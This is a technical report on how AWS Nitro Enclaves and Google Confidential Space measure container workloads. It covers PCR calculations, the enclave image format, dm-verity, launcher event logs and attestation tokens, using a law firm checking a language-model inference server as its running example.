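# How AWS Nitro Enclaves and Google Confidential Space measure containerized workloads

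## What does it mean to measure a container, and who could tamper with it?

AWS Nitro Enclaves and Google Confidential Space are cloud services that run a container inside an isolated virtual machine and give outside parties signed evidence of which software is running there. A container is a program that starts from its own packaged file system, so it behaves the same on any host. Both services are forms of confidential computing, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines in *Confidential computing* as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to shield a customer's code and data from outside access during processing.

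A law firm might want to send confidential contracts to a language model. A small company runs the model on an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests, in its own account at a cloud provider. The company has promised not to keep the prompts, but before sending anything, the firm wants proof that the program reading its contracts was built from the source code the firm has reviewed.

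Testing the server from outside will not provide that proof. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at unofficial resellers of well-known language models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, against 83.82% for Google's own service. These results are strong grounds for suspicion, but the paper treats a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and an endpoint that passes one week could serve a different model the next. Fingerprint tests also cover only the model, and no test from outside can show whether the server saves users' prompts to a log file.

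A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded where later software cannot overwrite it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns input of any length into a 32-byte string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string. So the firm needs to know the hash of the software it reviewed and how to check that the remote machine loaded software with that hash.

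### What an image digest covers

The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, maintains the format that most container tools share. A container image in this format contains layers and a configuration. Each layer is an archive of files to add, change or delete relative to the layer beneath it. For example, the first layer might hold a minimal Linux system, the second Python and an inference library, and the third the server program. The configuration is a short JSON file that holds the start command and its default arguments, the default environment variables, the user account, and labels, which are free-form notes such as the address of the source code. It also lists a hash of each uncompressed layer, in order.

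The manifest lists the hash and size of the configuration and then of every layer, from the base upwards as OCI requires. The image digest is the SHA-256 hash of this manifest.

Suppose the law firm's inference server reads an environment variable, `LOG_PROMPTS`, which the image sets to 0, and somebody rebuilds the image with only that value changed to 1. The layers keep their hashes, but the configuration file's hash changes. The manifest lists that hash, so the manifest's own hash changes too. Editing the start command, a label, or any file in a layer would also change the manifest's hash. This 32-byte digest therefore covers the whole image, and anyone who has the right digest from a trustworthy source can fetch the image from an untrustworthy one and check it by recomputing the hash, as OCI recommends. A name such as `inference-server:latest` doesn't allow this check, because whoever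 controls the registry can point the name at another image.

Two other hashes are easy to mistake for the image digest. The first is the image ID, which is the hash of the configuration alone. The second is the digest of an index, which lists one manifest for each processor type when an image supports several. A firm that compares an index digest with a manifest digest will see a mismatch even if nobody has tampered with the image.

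The bigger problem is that much of the configuration consists of defaults. Under the OCI specification, whoever creates the container can replace the start command and its arguments and supply environment variables, which are merged with those in the image. The small company can therefore start the reviewed image with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` and its digest will still be correct, because the digest covers only the package, not everything that determines how the server behaves. The digest also doesn't cover files the server downloads after it starts, including model weights.

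### The extend operation

A booting machine loads firmware, then a bootloader, a kernel, and eventually the container. Keeping a separate protected slot for the hash of each item would take memory without limit, so machines fold many hashes into a few registers. The classic home for these registers is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps them and signs their values; cloud providers supply a virtual version, the vTPM. The registers bear the name platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend it:

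new = H(old || H(data))

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives a worked example with real values from a virtual machine that uses AMD's SEV memory encryption. The register starts as all zeros. The firmware's version string, with hash `fa129a8f…`, goes in first, and a record of the type of confidential computing in use, with hash `6ac92413…`, goes in second:

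```
start                        00000000…
after the version string     H(00000000… || fa129a8f…) = 0c3684a7…
after the technology record  H(0c3684a7… || 6ac92413…) = 509f590b…
```

If the two events came in the opposite order, the register would end at H(H(00000000… || 6ac92413…) || fa129a8f…), a different value. Changing the data also changes the final value. For example, the technology record contains one byte that is 1 for AMD SEV and 3 for Intel TDX, Intel's equivalent. After one final event, the register holds `a0b5ff33…` on the AMD SEV machine and `0cca9ec1…` on the Intel TDX machine.

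Software also cannot return the register to an earlier value. To erase the second event, it would need some data X for which H(509f590b… || H(X)) equals 0c3684a7…, and nobody knows a feasible way to find such data for SHA-256. A malicious program that the machine has measured can add further entries, but it cannot remove its own. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, only a reboot of the guest, meaning the virtual machine rather than the physical host beneath it, resets the vTPM and so returns the register to zeros. At each reboot the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among virtual machines, loads a clean copy of the firmware. Without this precaution, an attacker who could restart a machine into doctored firmware could feed the register the hashes of legitimate software while running something else.

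The arithmetic protects only what goes into the register. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's vocabulary for this field, notes that a TPM collects nothing by itself and depends on another component to feed it values. In the usual remedy it describes, read-only firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each step relies on the previous component to measure correctly, and trust in the firmware rests on trust in whoever made it.

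Measuring software does not stop it from running. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the TPM specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, lets a platform enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Somebody else has to decide what to do about it. A hash taken at load time also doesn't show whether an attacker later exploited a bug in the running program. Google Cloud therefore relies on attestation for the period before the evidence is sent, and on a stripped-down operating system to protect the workload afterwards.

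A final register value is also hard to use, because a firmware update or a change in loading order alters it completely, and a checker can't tell from the new value which item changed. Machines therefore keep an event log alongside the registers, with one entry per measurement. The log needs no protection of its own, because a checker can replay it through the extend formula and compare the result with the signed register. If they match, the checker can trust the individual entries and judge them one at a time. A relying party can either compare a final value with one it computed in advance, as with Nitro Enclaves, or read facts from a replayed log, as with Confidential Space.

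### How the evidence travels

Birkholz and colleagues call the measured machine the attester. They call its measurements, and any other facts it reports about itself, evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the law firm, compares that result with its own policy to decide whether to send the prompts.

The attester gathers its register values and signs them with a key that the container's software cannot extract. It can include a random number from the verifier so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new. The verifier traces the signature to a certificate from a manufacturer or cloud provider it already trusts, replays the log if there is one, and compares the contents with values it considers good.

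The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the machine fetches the result from the verifier and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport that a government issued earlier. The machine and the relying party therefore have to agree on a verifier. In the background-check model, the machine gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice, much as an employer calls an applicant's former employer.

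Confidential Space normally follows the passport model. The machine sends its evidence to Google Cloud Attestation, which Google hosts, and receives a signed token to present elsewhere. Nitro Enclaves has no separate verifier by default. As AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes, the enclave obtains a signed document from the Nitro Hypervisor and attaches it to a request to an outside service, which compares the measurements with its own access policy. The outside service is then both verifier and relying party. A firm that wants to check a Nitro enclave without using AWS's key management service has to write the checking code itself.

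### Who could tamper

The law firm's problem involves four parties. The workload author builds the container image. The operator, in this case the small company, runs it in its own cloud account. The cloud provider owns the physical servers and the hypervisor. The relying party checks the evidence before it sends data or releases a key.

An author can ship a server that leaks prompts from its first day. Measurement doesn't protect against this, because the digest will match the harmful image. Google Cloud excludes supply-chain attacks on a workload's third-party dependencies from its threat model and assumes that somebody has reviewed and audited the image. The security argument therefore depends partly on the law firm's review of the source code and its confidence that the image was built from that source.

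These systems mainly aim to expose tampering by the operator, who chooses which image to start and with what settings. According to Google Cloud, the operator can also rewrite a disk while the machine is using it, intercept network connections, attach a serial console, or deprive the machine of memory to trigger poorly tested error handling in the workload. Google Cloud also considers attacks by a relying party, such as a data owner who submits malformed input to exploit a flaw in the workload. On a shared inference server, one customer could try this to reach another customer's prompts.

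The cloud provider is in a different position because it supplies the machinery that produces the evidence. If the small company swaps the image in a Nitro enclave, the measurements change, and the company cannot forge the hypervisor's signature over the old ones. But AWS wrote and runs the hypervisor, so a dishonest AWS could produce a signed false measurement. The law firm's main assurance against this is AWS's description of its own design, in which AWS states that no mechanism exists for anyone to log in to the hosts or read the memory of customers' machines. AWS acknowledges that an enclave has the same protection from the provider as an ordinary virtual machine on the same hardware; the enclave adds protection from the customer's own staff and software.

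In Google Confidential Space, who could tamper with the measurements depends on the processor technology. With AMD SEV, according to Google Cloud, Google controls both the firmware that takes the measurements and the vTPM that stores and signs them. With Intel TDX, Intel's module measures the firmware and holds the measurement registers, and an attacker who controls Google's hypervisor still cannot forge the attestation report.

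So convincing evidence about the operator may be weak evidence about the provider, and an argument that treats the two as one will claim too much. They are easy to confuse because the vendors use the word "operator" differently. AWS uses "cloud operators" to mean its own employees, while Google uses "workload operator" to mean the customer who runs the machine. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists cloud operators and a customer's own administrators as separate adversaries. In the following sections, "operator" means the party with the cloud account, never the provider.

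One organisation can hold several of these roles. Many inference companies write the server they run, which makes them both author and operator, so any restriction built into the image is one they chose for themselves. A bank that uses an enclave to hide customer records from its own administrators is both operator and relying party.

### Three systems, and what it means to pin a property

AWS launched Nitro Enclaves in 2020. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine. The customer starts it from an ordinary virtual machine rented on AWS's EC2 service and attaches it to that machine. The customer converts a container image into a bootable file, and the evidence consists mainly of hashes of that file's contents.

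Confidential Space boots a standard Google operating system image whose launcher downloads, measures and starts a single container. Google designed it for parties who do not trust one another, such as banks that pool data to find fraud without revealing their clients. The relying party receives its evidence as a token with readable fields, including the image digest.

This report compares the AWS and Google systems with Confidential Containers, an open-source project not tied to one cloud. Confidential Containers uses Kata Containers to run each pod (a group of containers that the cluster manager Kubernetes starts together) in its own virtual machine. Its evidence comes from the processor. A configuration document and a policy inside the virtual machine limit what the host may ask it to run.

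In comparing the three, we say that a system pins a property if changing the property changes the evidence, or if the guest rejects the change. The image digest pins the default value of `LOG_PROMPTS` but not the value the server runs with. To pin that value, a system must either include the override in the evidence or reject it inside the machine. If the system relies on the evidence alone, the server will still start with logging switched on, so the law firm is safe only if it checks the value in the evidence before sending the first contract.

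## What do the PCR values of a Nitro enclave cover?

A Nitro enclave boots from a single file, and the Nitro Hypervisor hashes nearly all of it. The default value of `LOG_PROMPTS` is stored in that file. An operator who wants the server to start with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` therefore has to build a different file, which changes two of the PCRs in the hypervisor's signed attestation document.

### From container image to boot file

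The workload author runs `nitro-cli build-enclave`, a command from AWS's toolkit, to convert a finished container image into an enclave image file (EIF) and print its measurements. According to AWS's *nitro-cli build-enclave*, the command works on any Linux machine, including one outside AWS, so the law firm can repeat the conversion on its own computer.

An EIF starts with a 548-byte header, followed by up to 32 sections, according to AWS's *aws-nitro-enclaves-image-format* (2024). Each section has a short header that gives the section's type and size, followed by its data.

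| Section | Contents | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A Linux kernel | Exactly one |
| Command line | Options that the kernel reads at boot | Exactly one |
| Ramdisk | An archive of files that the kernel unpacks into memory | `build-enclave` writes two |
| Signature | A certificate and a signature over PCR0 | Optional |
| Metadata | Notes on how and when somebody built the file | Required since format version 4 (March 2022) |

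The boot ramdisk comes first in the file and is the same for every application. It holds `init`, the first program the kernel starts, and a driver for the Nitro Secure Module, the device that software in the enclave uses to request its attestation document. The application ramdisk comes next and holds every file from the container image. It also holds two files that `build-enclave` writes from the image's configuration: `.cmd`, with the start command, and `.env`, with the environment variables.

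The security company Trail of Bits analyzed the EIF format in February 2024. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* describes how `init` loads the driver, makes the container's files the root of the file system, and runs the command in `.cmd` with the variables from `.env`. Both files are in the ramdisk, so the hypervisor hashes them with the rest of it. The hash covers only what is in the EIF, so it does not cover settings that a server fetches from outside the enclave after it starts.

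The conversion can change the image's behaviour. Under AWS's specification, the start command comes from the image's `CMD` setting, or from `ENTRYPOINT` if the image has no `CMD`. Docker combines the two when an image sets both, with `ENTRYPOINT` naming the program and `CMD` supplying its arguments. An image that relies on this could start differently in an enclave or fail to start, so its author should test the EIF as well as the container.

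The author can also convert the wrong image. If they ask for `inference-server:latest`, `nitro-cli` first looks for a local image of that name and contacts the registry only if it finds none. A stale local copy would therefore produce a valid EIF with correct measurements of an outdated server. Trail of Bits recommends reading the build logs to see which image the tool used, because Docker doesn't record where an image came from.

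The parent EC2 instance launches the enclave by giving up some of its own memory and processors, copying the EIF into that memory, and calling the hypervisor to start the enclave. The hypervisor loads the kernel and ramdisks into the enclave's memory without a bootloader, so there is no chain of components that must each measure the next one correctly. An enclave has no disk, so everything it boots from is in the EIF.

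### How the hypervisor computes PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2

Each of these registers starts at zero and receives a single extend operation. Nitro uses SHA-384, a relative of SHA-256 with a 48-byte output. In the formulas that Trail of Bits published, H is SHA-384 and 0^48 stands for 48 zero bytes:

```
PCR0 = H(0^48 || H(kernel || command line || all ramdisks))
PCR1 = H(0^48 || H(kernel || command line || boot ramdisk))
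PCR2 = H(0^48 || H(all other ramdisks))
```

When Trail of Bits wrote about the format, the best description of it was AWS's source code. AWS's specification, dated June 2024, confirms the formulas and adds that the section data is hashed into PCR0 in the order the sections appear in the file. This fits a Trail of Bits experiment in which swapping two sections changed PCR0. The hash covers the section data and, according to the specification, leaves out the section headers. AWS's user guide contradicts this by describing PCR0 as a measure of the file's contents "without the section data".

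QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers, contains a second implementation of the PCR calculation. *EIF (Enclave Image Format) related helpers* (Chowdhury, 2024) keeps three running hashes while reading the image file. It adds the kernel, command line and boot ramdisk to the hashes for PCR0 and PCR1, and any later ramdisk to the hashes for PCR0 and PCR2. A companion file, *AWS nitro-enclave machine* (Chowdhury, 2024), sets all registers to zero, extends each with its hash, and locks the first 16 so that software inside the enclave can't extend them further.

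This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chowdhury worked from AWS's published format and AWS's hypervisor is closed-source. Everyday use is a better test, because customers copy the values printed by `build-enclave` into the access policies of AWS's key management service. If the hypervisor used a different formula, these policies would deny access to every legitimate enclave.

### Which registers change when the software changes

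AWS prints the measurements of a sample application called `hello-world`. Here are the first eight of the 96 hexadecimal digits in each:

```
PCR0  7fb5c55b…
PCR1  235c9e60…
PCR2  0f0ac32c…
```

If the author changes the greeting and rebuilds the EIF with the same version of `nitro-cli`, only the application ramdisk is different. PCR0 and PCR2 cover that ramdisk, so both change, while PCR1 is still `235c9e60…`. If AWS instead ships a kernel with a security fix and the author rebuilds the old application with it, PCR0 and PCR1 change because they cover the kernel, and PCR2 is still `0f0ac32c…`.

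| What changes | PCR0 | PCR1 | PCR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application file, the start command or an environment variable | new | `235c9e60…` | new |
| The kernel, its command line, `init` or the driver | new | new | `0f0ac32c…` |
| The metadata or the signature | `7fb5c55b…` | `235c9e60…` | `0f0ac32c…` |

For the law firm's server, changing `LOG_PROMPTS` from 0 to 1 and replacing the whole program both fall in the top row. In either case, the firm sees two unfamiliar 48-byte values and has no event log showing what changed. It also can't compute PCR2 from the image digest, because PCR2 is a hash of an archive of unpacked files. To get the expected values, the firm must itself convert the reviewed image, which works only if the conversion produces the same bytes each time.

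A relying party that checks only PCR2 cannot detect a modified kernel. The operator could boot the reviewed application on a kernel that reads all of the server's memory and sends the prompts out through the parent instance, and PCR2 would still be correct. Checking only PCR1 is also insufficient, because enclaves with different applications have the same PCR1 value if their developers used the same boot files.

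The split also depends on the order of the ramdisks, not on their contents. In February 2026, Graf, an Amazon engineer, proposed code in *hw/nitro* that lets QEMU assemble an EIF from a kernel, a command line and a single ramdisk. QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* now documents the feature. The application in such a file is in the boot ramdisk, so PCR1 covers it. PCR2 has nothing left to cover, so by the published formula it is the hash of an empty string and is the same for every such file.

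### Who compiled the kernel?

PCR1 identifies the exact bytes of the kernel and `init`, but the law firm also needs to know what those bytes do. `nitro-cli` uses prebuilt copies of both, which AWS distributes with the tool. For version 1.2.2, Trail of Bits compared the files on an EC2 machine with those in AWS's public repository and with its own build from AWS's source code. The kernels on the machine and in the repository had the same hash (`127b32…`), but the kernel Trail of Bits built had a different one (`4b3719…`), probably because of a different configuration. For both `init` and the driver, all three hashes differed.

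Because of these differences, Trail of Bits couldn't confirm that AWS's source code matched its binaries. The differences don't show that anybody tampered with the files, since compilers often produce slightly different output from the same source. But users had to trust AWS unless they examined the compiled programs by hand.

An author can work around the problem by compiling all the boot files and publishing the recipe. AWS gives instructions for building the kernel, the driver, `init` and the tool that unpacks container images, with either Docker or the Nix build system. AWS's lower-level tool `eif_build` accepts any kernel, command line and ramdisks. If the resulting files differ from AWS's, the enclave's PCR1 will also differ from the usual value, and relying parties will need to know why.

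### The parent instance and the signer

PCR3 and PCR4 concern the machine that started the enclave and say nothing about the software inside it. PCR3 covers the parent instance's IAM role, a named set of permissions in an AWS account. PCR4 covers the parent's instance ID. Their formulas lack the inner hash:

```
PCR3 = H(0^48 || name of the role)
PCR4 = H(0^48 || instance ID)
```

In AWS's example, the role `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver` gives a PCR3 of `78fce75d…`, and the instance `i-1234567890abcdef0` gives a PCR4 of `08f996b5…`. Applying the PCR0 formula to the role's ARN gives a value that never matches. Chowdhury's code also extends PCR3 and PCR4 with the plain text and the other registers with a hash.

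The number in the role's name identifies the AWS account, so the law firm could use PCR3 to check that the enclave runs in the small company's account. PCR3 wouldn't show what the role allows, because the hash covers only the name and stays the same when the company adds permissions. PCR4 ties the enclave to one virtual machine and changes when the company replaces that machine.

PCR8 identifies who signed the EIF:

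```
PCR8 = H(0^48 || H(signing certificate))
```

When AWS builds `hello-world` with a signature, PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 stay the same, and the output also includes a PCR8 of `70da5833…`. The signature can't be part of PCR0, because the author signs PCR0. The hypervisor checks the signature against the PCR0 it computed. An enclave whose certificate has expired will not start. An EIF may carry several signatures, but the hypervisor checks only the first.

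Anyone who holds an EIF can sign it again. AWS's *nitro-cli sign-eif* describes a command that adds a signature to an existing file or replaces the one already there. If the operator re-signs the author's file with a new certificate, only PCR8 changes. If the author signs a new version of the software with the same certificate, PCR8 stays the same and PCR0 changes. PCR8 therefore identifies the signing certificate but not the software, and a relying party has to decide which of the two it cares about.

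PCR8 is useful only if the signing key stays secret. In 2024 Trail of Bits criticised AWS's recommended procedure because it required the enclave's author to copy the private key to an EC2 machine. AWS has since changed both `build-enclave` and `sign-eif` to accept a key held in its key management service.

The values become available at different times. The author has PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 as soon as the build finishes, and PCR8 once the file is signed. Anyone can compute PCR3 once the operator has chosen a role. PCR4 isn't available until the parent instance is running, because AWS assigns the instance ID at launch. If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, every PCR in the attestation document is set to zero, so the values computed in advance won't match.

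### Unmeasured metadata

The metadata section records the EIF's name and version, the build time and tools, Docker's full description of the original image, and any notes the image's author adds. According to the specification, no PCR covers this section, and the hypervisor checks only that it exists. Graf's code for QEMU fills it with `{}`, an empty record, even though the specification lists several fields as required.

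The operator can take any EIF and write the name and details of the reviewed image into its metadata without changing any PCR. This would mislead a person or tool that reads the metadata to find out what an enclave contains. Labels from the container image can probably be altered in the same way, because they have no file of their own in the ramdisk and are kept only in Docker's description, which anyone can edit.

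Because AWS hadn't said what the metadata section was for, Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine an attack through it and only advised against relying on it. The hypervisor's behaviour hasn't changed since, though AWS now documents it. Leaving the metadata out of the hash also helps the law firm reproduce the author's PCR values. The metadata includes the build time, so a PCR that covered it would differ with every build.

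### Section boundaries

The formulas join the sections end to end and leave out the headers that record their lengths. The hash therefore doesn't fix where one section stops and the next begins. Suppose the boot ramdisk ends in the bytes AB and the application ramdisk begins with CD. Somebody then moves the C across the boundary:

```
boot ramdisk   application ramdisk   joined for PCR0
…AB            CD…                   …ABCD…
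…ABC           D…                    …ABCD…
```

PCR0 is the same for both files. PCR1 changes because its data now ends in C, and PCR2 changes because its data now begins with D. Trail of Bits therefore recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 along with PCR0.

Trail of Bits called this property "a ticking pipe bomb" but judged that nobody could currently exploit it. They didn't explain why, but AWS's description of the boot process suggests a reason. The hypervisor places the ramdisks next to each other in memory, and the kernel reads them as a single archive. Moving the boundary between them leaves the same bytes in the same places, so the enclave boots the same system.

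The recommended check doesn't cover the boundary between the kernel and the command line. The two are always hashed together, so moving bytes from one to the other changes none of the three registers. An attacker could in principle remove options from the front of the command line by attaching them to the end of the kernel. But the attacker can't add, delete or reorder any bytes, which greatly limits the possible changes. Trail of Bits reported no working attack of this kind. Making an enclave's security depend on the first option in the command line would still be unwise.

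The formulas are the same today. Fixing them would be awkward for AWS, because it would change the PCR values of every existing EIF and break every access policy that lists those values.

### When two parsers disagree

At least two programs can parse an EIF. The hypervisor does so at launch, and an author or reviewer may first run `nitro-cli describe-eif`, which prints the file's measurements without starting it. The hypervisor's parser is secret, so Trail of Bits studied it by altering valid EIFs and trying to boot them. The parser rejected files with a wrong checksum. It accepted extra ramdisks, some damaged archives, and stray data between sections, and it ignored any section beyond the number given in the file's header.

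The public parser, by contrast, ignored the section count and section positions in the header, so for a maliciously constructed file it could print measurements that the hypervisor would not produce. The attestation document always carries the hypervisor's values, so a firm that already knows the right PCR0 and checks it can't be deceived by such a file. The risk is to somebody who receives an EIF from a stranger and approves it because the output of `describe-eif` shows the expected hash. Trail of Bits recommends building the EIF from source instead, or starting it and running `nitro-cli describe-enclaves`, which gets its values from the hypervisor.

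It is unclear whether AWS has fixed the discrepancy. The 2024 specification states how a parser should use the header, and AWS has updated its parsing library to the version in Docs.rs' *aws-nitro-enclaves-image-format 0.6.0*. AWS's *nitro-cli describe-eif* still describes the command as a way to read a file's measurements. But the library update doesn't show that the two parsers now agree, so the advice not to use `describe-eif` on untrusted files still makes sense.

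Chowdhury's parser in QEMU is closer to the behaviour that Trail of Bits observed. It follows the header's section count and positions, and it rejects a file whose header and section headers give different sizes. But its checksum leaves out stray data between sections, which the hypervisor includes, so QEMU would reject some files that the hypervisor accepts. QEMU's emulated enclave also can't produce an attestation document signed by AWS. The law firm could use QEMU to study an EIF on its own computer, but it would still need a real enclave to confirm the PCR values.

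## How does Confidential Space measure a container and report it in a token?

A Nitro enclave boots from one file that holds both the kernel and the application. In Confidential Space, Google supplies the operating system and the operator chooses the container it runs. The evidence therefore has to show that the machine booted a genuine Google image and that the image started a particular container with particular settings. If the small company starts the reviewed inference server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, the law firm can read that value in the attestation token.

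The operating system is a stripped-down version of Container-Optimized OS, Google's Linux system for running containers. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, it runs a single workload once and has no persistent storage. The production variant gives the operator no access, while the debug variant gives root access for testing with data that isn't sensitive. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* list a new version in every month of the first half of 2026.

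### Booting the Google image

The virtual machine starts with UEFI firmware that Google provides. The firmware loads shim, a small program that checks signatures, and shim loads the GRUB bootloader. GRUB reads its configuration file, loads the Linux kernel and passes it a command line. Before processing any data the operator could have changed, each component has to measure that data.

Google Cloud uses BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, to show why files should be measured before they are used. The flaw lets an attacker take control of GRUB through a modified configuration file. On a Confidential Space machine, the hash of the modified file is in a PCR before GRUB acts on the file. The attacker can run code but can't remove the hash, so the machine fails attestation.

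On AMD SEV, the measurements go into the vTPM's PCRs. On Intel TDX, they also go into registers that Intel's module holds: MRTD, which covers the initial firmware, and four RTMRs. This table, based on Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, shows the main registers for each stage:

| Stage | vTPM | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | PCR 0 (version number only) | MRTD (the firmware itself) |
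| Firmware settings and Secure Boot keys | PCRs 1, 3 and 7 | RTMR[0] |
| shim and GRUB | PCR 4 | RTMR[1] |
| GRUB's commands and files, the kernel and its command line | PCRs 8 and 9 | RTMR[2] |
| The container and its launch settings | PCR 13 | RTMR[3] |

Google leaves the firmware binary out of PCR 0, although the industry specification for PC firmware calls for the register to cover the whole binary. Google Cloud does this to keep the register stable, because it treats every launch of a virtual machine as a new computer and gives it the latest firmware. If PCR 0 covered the binary, a firmware change with no bearing on security, or even a new compiler, would alter the register and disrupt verification.

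PCR 0 does cover the firmware's version number, currently 2, and the type of confidential computing in use. These are the two events in the earlier worked example of the extend operation. On AMD SEV, Google could therefore replace the firmware without changing PCR 0, provided it kept the same version number. On Intel TDX, any change to the firmware changes MRTD, and a verifier needs a list of good values to compare MRTD with. *gce-tcb-verifier*, by deeglaze, describes tools for signing such reference values for Google's firmware.

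### dm-verity

Once the kernel is running, it needs the root file system, which holds the operating system's programs and services. Confidential Space checks this file system with dm-verity, a Linux feature that verifies each block of a disk as the kernel reads it. Hashing the whole file system at boot would be slow and wouldn't catch changes an operator makes to the disk afterwards.

Whoever builds the image hashes every block of the file system, packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single root hash remains. With typical settings, a block has 4,096 bytes and a hash has 32, so each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. A file system of 1 GiB shrinks to a root hash in four steps:

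```
262,144 data blocks -> 2,048 hash blocks -> 16 -> 1 -> root hash
```

When the kernel reads a data block, it checks the hashes on the path from that block up to the root hash. This takes at most four hash calculations. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails.

The kernel gets the 32-byte root hash from its command line, which GRUB has already measured, so that measurement covers every file in the root file system. If the operator replaces a system service on the disk but leaves the root hash alone, the kernel rejects the changed blocks. If they also supply a new root hash to match, the command line changes, and so does its measurement. The launcher is on a second read-only partition, which dm-verity also protects.

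### What the launcher records

The launcher first reads its settings from the metadata server, a Google Cloud service that gives each virtual machine the metadata variables its operator has set. The settings include the container image's address and any environment variables to add or replace. The image's author can restrict some of these settings with launch policy labels.

The launcher then downloads the image over an encrypted connection and stores it on a writable partition. dm-verity can't protect this partition, because Google didn't know its contents when it built the operating system. Confidential Space instead encrypts the partition with dm-crypt, adds integrity checks, and uses a new key for each boot. An operator who edits the disk can't produce valid data without the key, but could in principle restore an older encrypted block that was valid earlier in the same session. Google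 Cloud acknowledges this weakness and considers such attacks highly complex.

Before starting the container, the launcher measures it and its settings into PCR 13 or, on Intel TDX, into RTMR[3]. It also writes each measurement to an event log. The documentation for Google's open-source log library, pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2025), defines eleven types of event:

| Code | Event | Contents | Claim in the token |
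|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image reference | The address of the image | `image_reference` |
| 1 | Image digest | The hash of the manifest | `image_digest` |
| 2 | Restart policy | What to do when the container stops | `restart_policy` |
| 3 | Image ID | The hash of the image's configuration | `image_id` |
| 4 | Argument | One part of the start command | `args` |
| 5 | Environment variable | A name and its value | `env` |
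| 6 | Argument override | An argument from the operator | `cmd_override` |
| 7 | Environment override | A variable from the operator | `env_override` |
| 8 | Launch separator | Empty, or an error message if the launch failed | None |
| 9 | Memory monitoring | Whether monitoring is on | `monitoring_enabled` |
| 10 | GPU mode | The GPU's confidential computing mode | `cc_mode` |

The separator presumably lets a verifier tell measurements made during the launch from anything recorded later.

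The launcher hashes more than the text of each event. It puts the event's type and length in front of the contents and hashes the whole string. For `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, the string looks like this, with the numbers in hexadecimal:

```
50 00000012   05 0000000d   LOG_PROMPTS=1
```

The `50` marks an event from Container-Optimized OS, and `00000012` gives the length of what follows, 18 bytes. The `05` marks an environment variable, and `0000000d` gives the length of its text, 13 bytes. If the operator sets the variable to 0 instead, only the last byte of the string changes, but the hash is completely different.

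Hashing the lengths avoids the problem with section boundaries in Nitro's image files. An attacker can't move a character from one argument to the next without changing the hashes of both. They also can't relabel an operator's override as an ordinary variable, because the type code would change from `07` to `05`. Google's library is less strict about the boot-stage log. According to a warning in the library, the event types in that log are unverified and programs should use them only as hints.

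The list omits at least one program in the image. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, describes a program called Experiments that is also in the image.

The launcher applies optional configurations received over HTTP if the workload has authorised this. None of the eleven event types is dedicated to these configurations, so a token may not show which were active.

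### Replaying the log

To get a token, the launcher asks the vTPM for a quote, which is a signed statement of its PCR values. It sends Google Cloud Attestation the quote, the event log from the boot stages, and the launcher's own event log. On Intel TDX machines, TDX provides the quote, which covers MRTD and the RTMRs.

pkg.go.dev's *go-eventlog* (2024), which documents a related Google library, divides the verifier's work into checking the quote, replaying the log, and extracting information from the events. Google's open-source verification code shows what this involves for a vTPM. According to pkg.go.dev, the code checks that:

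- it trusts the key that signed the quote
- the signature is valid
- the quote contains the random number the verifier chose
- the PCR values sent with the quote match the hash inside it
- replaying the boot log gives those PCR values.

The code interprets the boot log only after that. A separate function replays the launcher's log against the same registers. The hosted service probably works in much the same way, but the published code doesn't prove it.

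If an attacker changes `LOG_PROMPTS=1` to `LOG_PROMPTS=0` in the launcher's log before it reaches the service, the service's hash of the altered text won't match the digest stored beside it. If the attacker changes that digest too, replaying the log produces a value that doesn't match the signed PCR 13.

A correct PCR 13 value proves little on its own. On an ordinary virtual machine with a vTPM, an operator with root access could run something else and still extend PCR 13 with the same events that the reviewed server would produce. RTMR[3] has the same limitation, since Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* confirms that users can extend it. The container's measurements are credible only if the registers for the earlier stages show that Google's image booted, because that image lets only the launcher decide what to record.

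Google Cloud Attestation compares the boot measurements with its list of approved values. It summarizes the result in a few token claims, which Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* defines. `swname` is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` if the image passed every check, and `swversion` gives the image's version. In 240500, for example, the first four digits mean May 2024 and the last two count the earlier images from that month. Debug images also have the `swname` `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE`, but their `dbgstat` claim is `enabled` instead of `disabled-since-boot`. On a debug image, the operator can log in and alter the container after the launcher has measured it.

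The container claims come from the launcher's log, as a bug in 2024 confirmed. Developers reorganising the launcher's code accidentally stopped sending the log. The fix by alexmwu (2024) restored it and added a test that expected an image digest beginning `adb59179`. Without the log, the test got an empty digest and an empty list of arguments.

The service also has to interpret each event the same way the operating system does. Google Cloud's example is a kernel command line containing `c='3,d=e'`. A program that splits the line at every comma would find a setting called `d`, while the kernel might treat the same characters as part of `c`. An attacker could exploit the difference to hide a setting from the service. Google avoids this by comparing the command line as a single string.

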